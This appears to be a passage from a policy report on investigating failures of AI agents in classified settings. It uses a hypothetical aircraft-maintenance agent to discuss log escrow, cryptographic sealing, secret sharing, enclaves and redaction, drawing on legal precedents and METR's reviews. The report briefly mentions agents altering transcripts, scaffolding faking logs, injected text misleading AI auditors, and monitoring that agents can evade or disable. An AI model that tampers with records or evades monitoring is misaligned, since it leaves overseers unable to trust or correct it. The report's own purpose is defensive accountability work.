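People who spend years inside an organisation may come to share its outlook, or avoid offending those who control their access. METR acknowledged that concern about access had influenced some of its drafting at OpenAI. The staff of Huawei's centre had the most obvious reason to go easy on the company and did not, which is the best reply to this objection. Payment seems to matter less than who appoints the investigators and who approves their report. But GCHQ was independent of Huawei and had its own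 reasons to be strict. If the Pentagon both grants an investigator's clearance and runs the AI system that failed, it can end the inquiry by withdrawing the clearance. Someone outside the Pentagon should have to approve any withdrawal.

Vetting delays are easier to deal with. The government can clear a group of AI specialists in advance, then assign some of them when an incident occurs. Moving a vetted person between jobs within the Pentagon takes about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. New applicants may also get through faster, since officials claim that AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Faster checks may help less than this suggests, because adjudication now takes about twice as long as the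 investigation for a Secret clearance. Pending investigations also rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

The complaint that too few people qualify is harder to answer. An investigator of a military agent may need to understand language models, the software around them and the work the agent was doing, and only some of the people who know all this are citizens who would accept vetting. A mixed team could ease the shortage. Uncleared specialists could write the analysis software and try it on invented logs, and a cleared colleague could run it on the real log. In the maintenance case, the specialists could build a test that shows whether the agent confuses flight profiles without learning which profile the aircraft flew. This works less well when nobody knows what to look for, because the cleared colleague may not recognise something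 odd in the log.

The most serious objection is that a cleared investigator may find the cause and be unable to publish it. CTIVD published a complete report, but its question was narrow and its answer was mostly that the services had found nothing. The Senate's investigators could publish only about a thirteenth of their study. Investigators can protect themselves by agreeing at the outset who will review the report and on what grounds the reviewers may remove text. They can also publish an account of their access. The DNFSB's report to Congress lists each refused document, why its staff wanted it, and the date and reason for the refusal, apparently without revealing any secrets. If the maintenance investigators did the same, readers who never saw an engine table would at least know that the contractor had withheld the document store's history, and could take that into account when judging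 the finding.

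## Can logs be sealed now and opened later?

An investigator may wait more than six months for a clearance, and an argument over access can last much longer. In the meantime, someone has to keep the log safe and make sure nobody rewrites it. One method is escrow, in which the operator encrypts the log and gives the log, its keys or both to a third party. The third party releases them only under conditions agreed beforehand.

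### Where the log sits, who holds the keys and what opens it

An escrow arrangement involves three separate choices: where to store the encrypted log, who holds the keys, and what event opens it. If the contractor in the maintenance case stores the log in its own building and gives the only key to a government office, it could still destroy the log. If it sends the log to the government but keeps the only key, it could refuse to decrypt the log. So there should be a copy outside the contractor's control and keys that the contractor can't withhold.

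Software companies already use escrow for source code. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes how this works in the UK. A customer normally gets only the compiled program and could not repair it if the maker went bankrupt. The maker therefore deposits the source code with an agent, which releases it to the customer if the maker becomes insolvent or seriously neglects its maintenance duties. The agent's tests of the deposit range from a basic inventory of the files to rebuilding the whole program. Without testing and regular updates, the deposit may be useless by the time the customer receives it.

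ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, runs a stricter scheme. Its *Registrar Data Escrow Specifications 2024* (2024) requires companies that sell domain names to deposit their registration records with an escrow agent every week, and the largest must also deposit new records daily. The agent checks each deposit, reports a missing or faulty one within 24 hours, and hands the records over within 24 hours of a signed notice from ICANN. A company may not choose an agent that shares its owners, managers or staff.

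ICANN's agents can decrypt what they hold. In an older scheme for registries, the agent decrypted each deposit to check it and then destroyed the readable copy (ICANN, 2007). Even brief access to the maintenance log would be a problem, because the escrow agent might not be allowed to see the flight record or the engine table. An agent for secret logs should therefore store the file without being able to open it.

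Insolvency is an easy trigger for opening the log because it can be readily established, but people may disagree about whether an AI agent failed until they have read its log. The contractor's agreement should therefore open the log after an event that anyone can confirm without it, such as an inspector rejecting a part that the agent released or a safety board opening an inquiry.

### Proving that a record hasn't changed

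A commitment lets an investigator check whether someone replaced a log before the investigator arrived, while encryption only hides the log. A commitment relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The common function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

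To commit to a record m, the contractor picks a random value r, puts it in front of the record, and computes

c = H(r || m)

where H is the hash function and || joins the two pieces. The contractor gives c to an outsider on the day it writes the record, and keeps r and m secret. When an investigation opens the record, the contractor hands over r and m and the investigator repeats the calculation. If the result equals c, the record is the one that existed on the day of the deposit.

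The random value r is needed because many records are easy to guess. In the maintenance case, the only unknown in the flight record might be whether it names profile A or profile B. If the hash didn't include r, anyone who had the fingerprint and knew the record's format could hash both versions, see which one matched, and learn a Secret fact. If r is 32 random bytes, they would also have to guess r from 2^256 possibilities. The contractor needs a new r for every record and must store it as carefully as the record itself, because the contractor can't open the commitment without r.

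The closest precedent for secret government records is a proposal for nuclear talks with North Korea. The United States had asked for a complete list of nuclear sites, which North Korea might fear would become a list of targets. To resolve this deadlock, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes that North Korea write the full declaration at the start but hand over only its cryptographic fingerprint, then reveal the sites one at a time as talks and inspections progress. Each entry would have layers, so that North Korea could disclose a site's location before the number of warheads there. Inspectors would contribute a random number to each entry to prove that North Korea wrote the entry after receiving the number.

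Layers would suit the maintenance log too. The contractor could first reveal which edition of the engine table the agent used, and later show the limits to someone with permission to read them.

### One fingerprint for a million entries

An agent's log has too many entries for the contractor to deposit a commitment to each one by hand. A hash chain links the entries by including each entry's fingerprint in the next. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 501. *NovaFabric* traces this method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

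However, someone who controls the whole log can alter entry 500 and recompute every later fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, points out that only a fingerprint held elsewhere exposes such a rewrite. The contractor should therefore regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider. But to check one old entry against the deposited fingerprint, an investigator would have to follow the chain through every later entry.

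A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The contractor hashes every entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one fingerprint remains, called the root. With 1,048,576 entries (2^20), this takes 20 rounds of pairing. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the contractor supplies the entry and the 20 fingerprints needed to recompute the root, one for each round. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints take 640 bytes, whereas a list of all the entries' fingerprints would take about 34 megabytes. The investigator recomputes the root and compares it with the deposited one. If every entry has its own random value, the 20 fingerprints reveal nothing about the other parts that the agent judged.

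In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined a chain and a tree in a recorder for AI agents. They edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone caught the changes at nine positions but missed those to the last event, because there was no later event to check it against. With the tree added, the recorder caught them all. It could detect a complete second version of the log only by comparing it with roots deposited outside the recorder.

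Sealing a log this way takes little computing. In one set of tests, the median time to record an event rose from 20.3 microseconds with plain logging to 47.6 with all the protections, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports recording about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core, far faster than an agent acts.

The recorder also gives every event its own encryption key, so the contractor could open three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. It leaves out the agent's chain of thought, partly to protect privacy and intellectual property, but keeps fingerprints of the documents the agent retrieved. An investigator in the maintenance case could compare these with fingerprints of the old and current engine tables to find out which edition the agent had, without reading either. If the agent had the current table, the investigator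 would still lack the chain of thought, which might reveal a mistaken flight profile.

Sealed logs can comply with deletion rules. The system in *aiAuthZ* makes the contents of old entries unrecoverable but keeps their fingerprints, so the chain still passes its checks. In the maintenance case, the work order's fingerprint would have to include a random value that the contractor deletes along with the contents. Otherwise someone could identify the mechanic by trying each name on the staff list until the fingerprint matched.

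The contractor should seal entries as the agent writes them. In the Hugging Face case, where agents altered some of the transcripts, a commitment made afterwards would have preserved the altered versions. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that depositing a root every 100 events leaves a 100-second gap if the agent produces one event a second. During that gap, an intruder could rewrite the newest entries undetected. Bindschaedler's team deposited roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They suggest that using an auditor or time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides already trust the same one.

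### Splitting the key among three holders

Anyone who holds the only key to a sealed log can open it secretly, refuse to open it, or lose the key. Secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, can divide a key among three holders so that any two can recover it but one alone learns nothing about it.

The method hides the secret on a straight line because it takes two points to determine a line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the random slope is 3. The line is f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11, where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The secret is the value at x = 0, and each holder gets the value at a different nonzero x.

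| Holder in the maintenance case | x | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Government custodian | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Independent board | 3 | 16 | 5 |

If the contractor and the board combine their shares, they can see that the line goes from 10 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 3. The change over those two steps is −5, which equals 6 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The contractor alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. Every secret from 0 to 10 fits that point with some slope, so the contractor's share doesn't narrow down the secret. Real keys are far too large to guess, and the software uses a much larger prime number than 11.

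The custodian and the board could open the log if the contractor refused or went bankrupt. The contractor and the board could open it if the government withheld its share. If the board had no members, as can happen when a government leaves seats vacant, the contractor and the custodian could still open it. However, those two could also open it without telling the board. That would let them prepare a defence, though they couldn't later pass off an altered version, because it wouldn't match the deposited root.

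Requiring all three shares would prevent this, but then losing one share would lock the log for good. This happened to the International Association for Cryptologic Research in its 2025 election. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that three trustees each held a share of the key, and the association needed all three shares to read the result. One trustee lost his share, so the association had to annul the election. The journalist Turner reports that it adopted a two-out-of-three rule for the rerun.

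Anyone who combines two shares can read everything encrypted with that key. The contractor should use a new key each day, so that opening the log for the day of the faulty release doesn't expose a year of maintenance records.

### The public logs behind website certificates

Merkle trees already protect very large logs on the web. A browser checks a website's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right site. If a certificate authority issued a bank's certificate to a criminal, the criminal could impersonate the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes public logs in which site owners can look for certificates they never requested. The logs also provide consistency proofs, which show that today's log still contains everything in an earlier version. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

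A dishonest log could still show different versions to different people, so Laurie and colleagues say users must treat each log as a trusted third party. The contractor in the maintenance case could give one root to the custodian and another to the board. The custodian and the board could catch this by comparing their roots, which reveals none of the log's contents.

These logs are expensive to run. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, spent nearly seven figures a year on cloud services for its logs. Each section of a log held seven to ten terabytes, and Let's Encrypt decided to move to a cheaper design that stores the log as plain files. Feisty Duck reports that five organisations run the logs that record most of the world's certificates, and that a log must be retired after some failures. One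 contractor's log would be far smaller, but a national service for secret AI logs might also depend on a few organisations, and they would need secure buildings.

Many site owners can look for false certificates because certificates are public. Outsiders can't check a sealed log for errors, but they can check that officials eventually open it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for secret US surveillance orders. A judge who issued a secret order would post on a public ledger a binding promise to disclose it later (New Electronics, *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*). Operators could post similar promises to disclose reports of secret AI incidents.

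### Logs that are wrong before anyone seals them

A seal can't show that a log was true or complete when the operator sealed it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to an agent's scaffolding and then made the scaffolding write false records. The scaffolding left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its checks all 28 times.

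The same researchers examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in each one, only the scaffolding wrote the log. Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejected a model's reply if it contained several tool calls, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

The researchers' remedy is a second record, not written by the scaffolding, of what passes between the scaffolding and the model. In their strictest test, comparing it with the scaffolding's record exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Without the second record, the best AI reader noticed only about half of the alterations. This is strong evidence that investigators need a second record more than a better way to read the first.

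Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example of a signed log that passes every check but lists three emails, while the mail server recorded four. Even the server's record doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account. Zhao also shows that a claim about an agent is easier to disprove than to confirm. In the maintenance case, one release based on the old table disproves the claim that the agent always used current limits. To confirm the claim, an investigator would need the stock system's record of every release and the document store's record of the table it supplied each time.

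The AI provider could be another independent source, even under zero data retention. It could keep a cryptographic commitment to each prompt and answer instead of the text, and give the contractor the random values used to create it. An investigator could then check the contractor's log against the provider's commitments.

Philippe and colleagues partly solved the problem of missing entries. They divided the map of North Korea into 151,200 points and gave every point, even the empty ones, a place in the Merkle tree. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show what it had committed to for that point. The contractor could reserve a place for every part in the stock system in the same way. If an inspector found a worn part that the agent had released, and its place in the tree was recorded as "no decision", the contractor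 could not add a decision afterwards. This would expose a missing entry but not a false one. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which describes a later system for tracking warheads, similarly treats such cryptography as a complement to other verification methods.

### Answers from inside secure hardware

An investigator may be able to get an answer from a sealed log without reading it. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave also issues an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program it is running.

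In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) put an AI auditor in an enclave and let it inspect private files. Each question gets one of only four answers: true, false, unsure or error. An answer therefore reveals at most two bits, so 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits. Rowstron tested the system on the software behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private.

An investigator in the maintenance case could ask whether the table in the agent's context matched the current edition. An 80-bit limit would prevent someone from extracting a long document but wouldn't protect small secrets. The question "Did the aircraft fly profile B?" reveals the profile in one answer, and nine yes-or-no questions are enough to find any whole-number engine limit from 1 to 512 hours. An official would therefore have to approve the questions.

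The files can also contain text designed to mislead the auditor. Rowstron doesn't claim to prevent this, and relies on a signed record of everything the auditor read so that the culprit can be caught later. An incident log is particularly risky for an AI auditor to read, because it may contain the same malicious text that misled the first agent. Rowstron's prototype also sends material to an outside commercial model for analysis, which would be unacceptable for a Secret flight record.

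Secure hardware was expensive until recently. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests on a small language model in an enclave. The tests cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the enclave. Most of the expense came from using ordinary processors, since a graphics chip did the work for $0.12. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 per cent with careful configuration, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology.

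Availability is now a bigger obstacle than speed. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for governing AI in use, rates attested AI services as feasible in the near term but reports that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any. Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, and Schnabl and colleagues warn that one broken enclave can leak the data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that independent teams try to forge attestations before anyone relies on them.

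### Permission to read and the risk of theft

Having the key doesn't give an investigator the right to read the log. Even if the custodian and the board agree to open it, she needs a clearance and any export licence that the contents require. The export exemptions for encrypted storage cover only unclassified data, so the contractor would have to keep the flight record in a store approved for Secret material. One Merkle tree could still cover both stores. The investigator could open the engine table first and, if it was the old edition, might never need the flight record.

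An escrow store would also attract spies, especially if it held logs from many operators. A thief would get only encrypted files at first but could keep them in case the keys leaked. Someone has to pay for storage, replace key holders who leave, and regularly test that the deposits still open. Hash functions also weaken with age. Philippe and colleagues cite SHA-1, an older function for which researchers produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint. Logs that must last for the life of an aircraft may therefore need new commitments from time to time.

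### Leaving the log with the operator

A simpler option is to leave the log with the operator and impose a legal hold after an incident. The operator already has cleared staff, approved rooms and the software to read the log. This avoids creating a second copy that could be stolen and paying an outside key holder. Investigators can also examine the log alongside the document store and other systems the agent used. If a court ordered the hold, it can punish an operator that destroys evidence. Many operators will want to find the fault as much as the investigator does.

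But a hold can't save a log that has already expired or changed. It also leaves the operator in charge of evidence about its own mistakes. This can go wrong even under a court's supervision, as it did when the NSA destroyed data it had promised to keep. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges that if the operator runs the log, people still have to trust the operator, even if the log is append-only, meaning that software can add entries but not change old ones.

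The contractor could keep the log and deposit only a Merkle root with the custodian and the board every hour. A year of roots would take up about 280 kilobytes and reveal none of the contents. If the contractor changed an entry after the deposit, the log would no longer match the root. If the contractor deleted the log, the deletion would be obvious but the contents would be gone.

For an office assistant, hourly roots and a legal hold are probably enough. For an agent that approves aircraft parts, a second encrypted copy of the log with a split key is worth the extra cost and risk, because the log may be the only evidence of why the agent released a part that later failed in flight.

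## How much can be cut from a log before it stops explaining the failure?

Once the key holders open a sealed log, investigators with the right permissions can read all of it. Other operators, the model's developer and the public usually get an edited version. A good edit removes the secrets but still shows why the agent failed. In the maintenance case, removing one figure is enough to hide the cause.

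### Five ways to keep a secret out of a report

Deletion leaves a gap where the secret text was and keeps every other word as written, so readers know they are reading the evidence and not someone's account of it. The US Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to mark how much they have deleted and under which exemption, so a reader can tell whether a gap hides a mechanic's name or a classified flight profile. Careless deletion can expose the secret. In 2005 the US military published a report on the killing of an Italian intelligence officer, Nicola Calipari, at a checkpoint in Baghdad, and readers recovered the blacked-out passages by copying them into another document.

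Paraphrasing puts the secret passage into other words, as the Hugging Face investigators did with some of the agents' reasoning. A paraphrase can be accurate and still mislead. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, but the public wording would also have fit 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

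Aggregation replaces individual entries with totals. The contractor in the maintenance case might disclose that the agent passed 212 parts in March and that nine of them were over the current limit. If all nine came after the limits changed, an old table becomes the more likely cause, but the totals can't show what happened to any one part. Small totals can also help someone re-identify the people behind the data.

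Substitution replaces the secret text with a statement that keeps what the reader needs. It takes more skill than deletion because the writer has to understand both the secret and the investigation.

The last method is to write a separate releasable summary, intended from the start for people who can't see the log. Although this is the easiest version to read, it is also the hardest to check because it has no gaps to mark where it departs from the log. The contractor's customers can learn what went wrong from the sentence "The agent used a superseded table", but it gives them no evidence.

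### Telling the causes apart

A cut is harmless to an investigation if the reader can still tell the competing causes apart. Let L be the full log and r(L) the edited version. If two different causes would produce the logs L1 and L2, r(L1) must differ from r(L2). To protect the secret, r should also give the same text for any two logs that differ only in the secret.

The table applies this to the two explanations in the maintenance case.

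| | Old table | Mistaken profile |
|---|---|---|
| Profile in the flight record | B | B |
| Limit for profile B in the agent's table | 400 hours | 320 hours |
| Limit the agent applied | 400 hours | 400 hours |
| What remains if the contractor deletes the table, the profile and the reasoning | Part at 350 hours, released | Part at 350 hours, released |
| "The agent's table gave a limit below 350 hours for the profile in the flight record" | False | True |

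After the deletions, both explanations produce the same text, but the sentence in the last row distinguishes them. If that sentence is true, the agent had a limit that should have made it reject the part, so the fault lies in how it handled the information. If it is false, the agent had the old table. Readers learn only which side of 350 the limit fell on, and nothing about the profile unless they have other information.

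The sentence works only for the causes its writer thought of. Suppose the flight record had wrongly named profile A. A current table gives 400 hours for A, so the sentence would be false, as it would be with an old table. A second sentence giving the table's edition would distinguish the two causes. If the first sentence is false, a superseded table would suggest that the old limits were at fault, and a current one would suggest an error in the flight record. The contractor should let cleared investigators explore the possible causes before anyone edits the log for a wider audience, because editing it earlier may remove the only sign of a cause that nobody has yet considered.

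Compilation is a risk here too, because a US engineer who already has the current engine table could infer profile B from a limit below 350 hours. The contractor could give her a version that omits the part's hours and refers to "a limit below the part's hours". She could still tell whether the cause was an old table or an agent's error, but not whether the part had 350 hours on profile B or 410 on profile A. The contractor would also have to ensure that she never received the other version, because the two together would reveal the profile.

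Sometimes no wording can explain the failure without revealing the secret, because the cause is itself secret. If an agent failed because it misjudged the range of a classified radar, an explanation that lets engineers correct the error may have to give the range. Investigators can then tell the public only that they know the cause and have told people who can fix the error.

Readers have to trust whoever wrote a substituted sentence. A second cleared person should compare each one with the original, and the contractor could deposit a cryptographic commitment to every passage it removes. If the government declassifies the log in 30 years, historians could then check whether the substituted sentences were true.

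### Substitutes for secret evidence in criminal trials

American courts have worked with substitutions since 1980, when Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act. Before then, defendants who had held secret jobs could threaten to reveal at trial what they knew, and prosecutors sometimes dropped charges to prevent it. The Act lets a judge decide before the trial what classified information the defence may use.

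When prosecutors hand over evidence, the judge may let them delete classified details, supply a summary, or admit the facts that the classified material would tend to prove. Prosecutors can make this request to the judge alone. A defendant who wants to disclose classified information at trial must give notice, and the judge decides at a hearing what is relevant and admissible. The government may then propose a summary or an admission in place of the classified information. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would.

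If the substitute isn't good enough, the attorney general can still block disclosure, but the judge then normally dismisses the case. The judge may instead dismiss only some charges, exclude a witness, or decide a disputed point against the government. In 1989 a judge dismissed the charges against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, after finding the proposed substitutions inadequate. The attorney general had refused to release the originals.

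When Zacarias Moussaoui was prosecuted over the attacks of 11 September 2001, he wanted testimony from captured members of al-Qaeda, whom the government would not produce. In 2004 a federal appeals court, using the Act as a guide, accepted that written statements drawn from interrogation reports could replace their testimony. But it rejected the government's draft and wanted the statements to keep the reports' own words as far as possible. Investigators who have to paraphrase a chain of thought could follow the same rule, because an agent's exact words can show where it went wrong.

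A safety inquiry could adopt a similar standard and require a substitute to leave readers with substantially the same ability to explain the failure, but this would be harder to apply. A judge knows the charges and can ask whether a document helps to answer them, whereas investigators may not know at first which facts matter. Admissions are also less useful to investigators. A court can treat an admission as settling the point against the party that makes it. But the contractor might admit that a table was old, which is cheap to fix, to avoid questions about whether its agent confuses flight profiles. Investigators would still need the log to check whether the admission was true.

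The greatest difference is that a prosecutor who withholds too much can lose the case, while an operator that withholds too much from a voluntary inquiry usually loses nothing. A regulator could change this by presuming the worse explanation. If the contractor would not provide an adequate substitute, the regulator could assume that the agent confuses profiles and suspend it until tests showed otherwise.

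### The widows' suit over a B-29

A trial judge tried something similar in the case that established the modern state secrets privilege, which lets the US government keep military secrets out of court. On 6 October 1948, a B-29 bomber on a flight to test secret electronic equipment had an engine fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. The crash killed six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers. The civilians' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

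According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the trial judge then ruled that the widows had good reason to see the documents. The secretary of the Air Force responded by filing a formal claim of privilege because the aircraft had been on "a highly secret mission". The Air Force's top lawyer swore that releasing the material would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three survivors about anything unclassified.

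The judge, William Kirkpatrick, ordered the Air Force to show him the documents so he could decide whether they were privileged. The Air Force refused to do even that, maintaining that only the government could decide what to withhold, according to the ABA Journal article *March 9, 1953*. Kirkpatrick therefore treated negligence as established and awarded damages, and an appeals court agreed.

The Supreme Court reversed the judgment by six votes to three without reading the report. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that control over evidence "cannot be abdicated to the caprice of executive officers". But he held that if the circumstances show a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets, judges should accept the claim of secrecy without insisting on seeing the evidence, even alone in their chambers. The more a party needs a document, the harder a judge should probe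 the claim, but no need overrides a genuine military secret. Vinson doubted the widows' need because they had turned down the chance to question the survivors. In criminal cases, the government must either reveal its secrets or give up the prosecution, but he refused to apply that rule because here the government was the defendant. The widows later settled for $170,000, about three quarters of the original award.

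The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the dead civilians found it in 2000. It described an engine fire in an aircraft that lacked heat shields required by the Air Force's technical orders, mistakes by the crew, and civilians who had not been properly briefed on how to escape. It did not explain how the secret equipment worked. In a petition to the Supreme Court, the families blamed errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, and alleged that the Air Force's sworn statements were false (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press). In January 2004, the government denied fraud and asked a Philadelphia court to dismiss the families' new suit (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004).

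The families lost in *Herring v. United States* (2005). A federal appeals court noted that the sworn statements could refer to the workings of the B-29 as well as to the electronic equipment, and that on this reading they were not clearly false. The report disclosed which electronics squadron ran the project and that the mission needed a bomber able to fly above 20,000 feet. Government lawyers could reasonably have thought such details sensitive in the early Cold War.

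Critics disagree. Barry Siegel's book *Claim of Privilege* presents the report as containing no secrets but many signs of negligence, according to the ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book*. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argued that the justices should never have ruled without reading the report. Justice Neil Gorsuch also cited it in a 2022 dissent in another secrecy case, as a warning against accepting such claims on trust.

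The two sides are partly answering different questions. The appeals court had to decide whether anyone had committed fraud, which is very hard to prove after 50 years, and it may well have been right that nobody had. But an honest claim of secrecy could have covered far too much of the report. The Air Force could have deleted the squadron's name, the altitude and every mention of the equipment, and the rest would still have explained the fire. Vinson observed that nothing linked the equipment to the crash. He concluded that the widows could manage without the report, but this was a better reason to give them an edited copy. The survivors could describe the fire, but they may not have known what the mechanics had left undone.

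### Judges, special advocates and an appeals panel

Judges in American courts now commonly read disputed documents in private, as Kirkpatrick proposed, though *Reynolds* still allows them to uphold a secrecy claim without doing so. In 1974 Congress strengthened private review by letting judges in freedom of information cases examine classified documents and decide whether the classification was proper, but in practice they usually defer to the agency.

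Private review works best when a judge can see that a passage has nothing to do with national security. A judge could easily have noticed that a missing heat shield was not a military secret, but would find it much harder to notice that deleting the words "profile A" from an agent's reasoning makes two explanations indistinguishable. The judge also hears only from the side that wants secrecy, so a judge reviewing an AI log would need a technical adviser with a security clearance.

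One lawsuit over a computer system shows how long secrecy can hide a simple mistake. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, sued in 2006 after the US government put her on its no-fly list. The government fought for years to keep the reasons secret. After a trial in 2013, Judge William Alsup found that an FBI agent had misunderstood the instructions on a form and ticked the wrong boxes, and he ordered the government to correct its records. The government could have explained this mistake in one sentence without disclosing how it identifies terrorists.

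Since 1997, Britain has allowed security-cleared lawyers called special advocates to represent people excluded from closed hearings, first in immigration cases and later in others. Special advocates can argue that the government should disclose more. They can speak freely with the person they represent until they have read the secret material, but afterwards they normally need permission, so they often can't ask the one person who might know why a piece of evidence is wrong. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts, must be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocate effective instructions. If the government would not disclose that much, it could not rely on the secret evidence.

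A special advocate could be very useful in the maintenance case. Before opening the log, the advocate could ask an uncleared engine specialist which facts would distinguish the possible causes. The specialist might answer that the cause depends on whether the limit for the stated profile was below the part's hours. The advocate could then read the log and argue for a sentence that states this fact. The method would fail if the log contained a relevant fact that the specialist had not thought to mention.

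Anyone, including people outside an investigation, may ask a US agency to review a particular classified document for release. If the agency refuses, or fails to decide within a year, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which consists of senior officials from several departments and agencies. The panel also hears challenges from cleared people who think a document is wrongly classified. During its first two decades, the panel released at least some of the text that agencies had withheld in most of the documents it decided on, which suggests that agencies often cut too much.

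But appeals can take years, so the panel suits historians better than a regulator deciding whether to ground aircraft. It also considers only classification, so if the contractor deleted the agent's reasoning as a company secret, or the engine table because of export law, the panel could not restore either.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's private report

No judge or appeals panel routinely checks the cuts that AI companies make to their own safety reports, although California requires large developers to describe and justify redactions in some documents. Anthropic lets outside reviewers read more than it publishes. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could assess the redactions as well as the argument. In a review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic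 left out of the public version.

A review from October 2026 shows how much such passages can matter. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other things, the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its argument has eight main claims, some about the models and others about the safeguards around them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined this argument using the company's internal version.

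They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They had less confidence in the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring of AI agents was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had disclosed that its monitoring missed some agent activity and that there were simple ways to disable it. It kept the specific weaknesses private to keep them out of search results and the text that future models learn from.

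This cut did little harm to readers who wanted to know the overall level of risk, because the reviewers' conclusion rested mostly on the models' limited abilities. But readers with only the public version could not tell whether the monitoring was fairly strong or weak. Jurkovic and colleagues partly made up for the missing examples by publishing their judgment, which conveys the examples' effect without describing them. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication review.

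Readers got less of the evidence the following month, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive access to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

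The right to disclose what is missing helps readers decide how much to trust the published evidence. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR could assure readers that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. In November, it had to tell readers that redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Without that warning, they would have had no reason to trust the published evidence less. But readers still can't weigh the redacted evidence themselves, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

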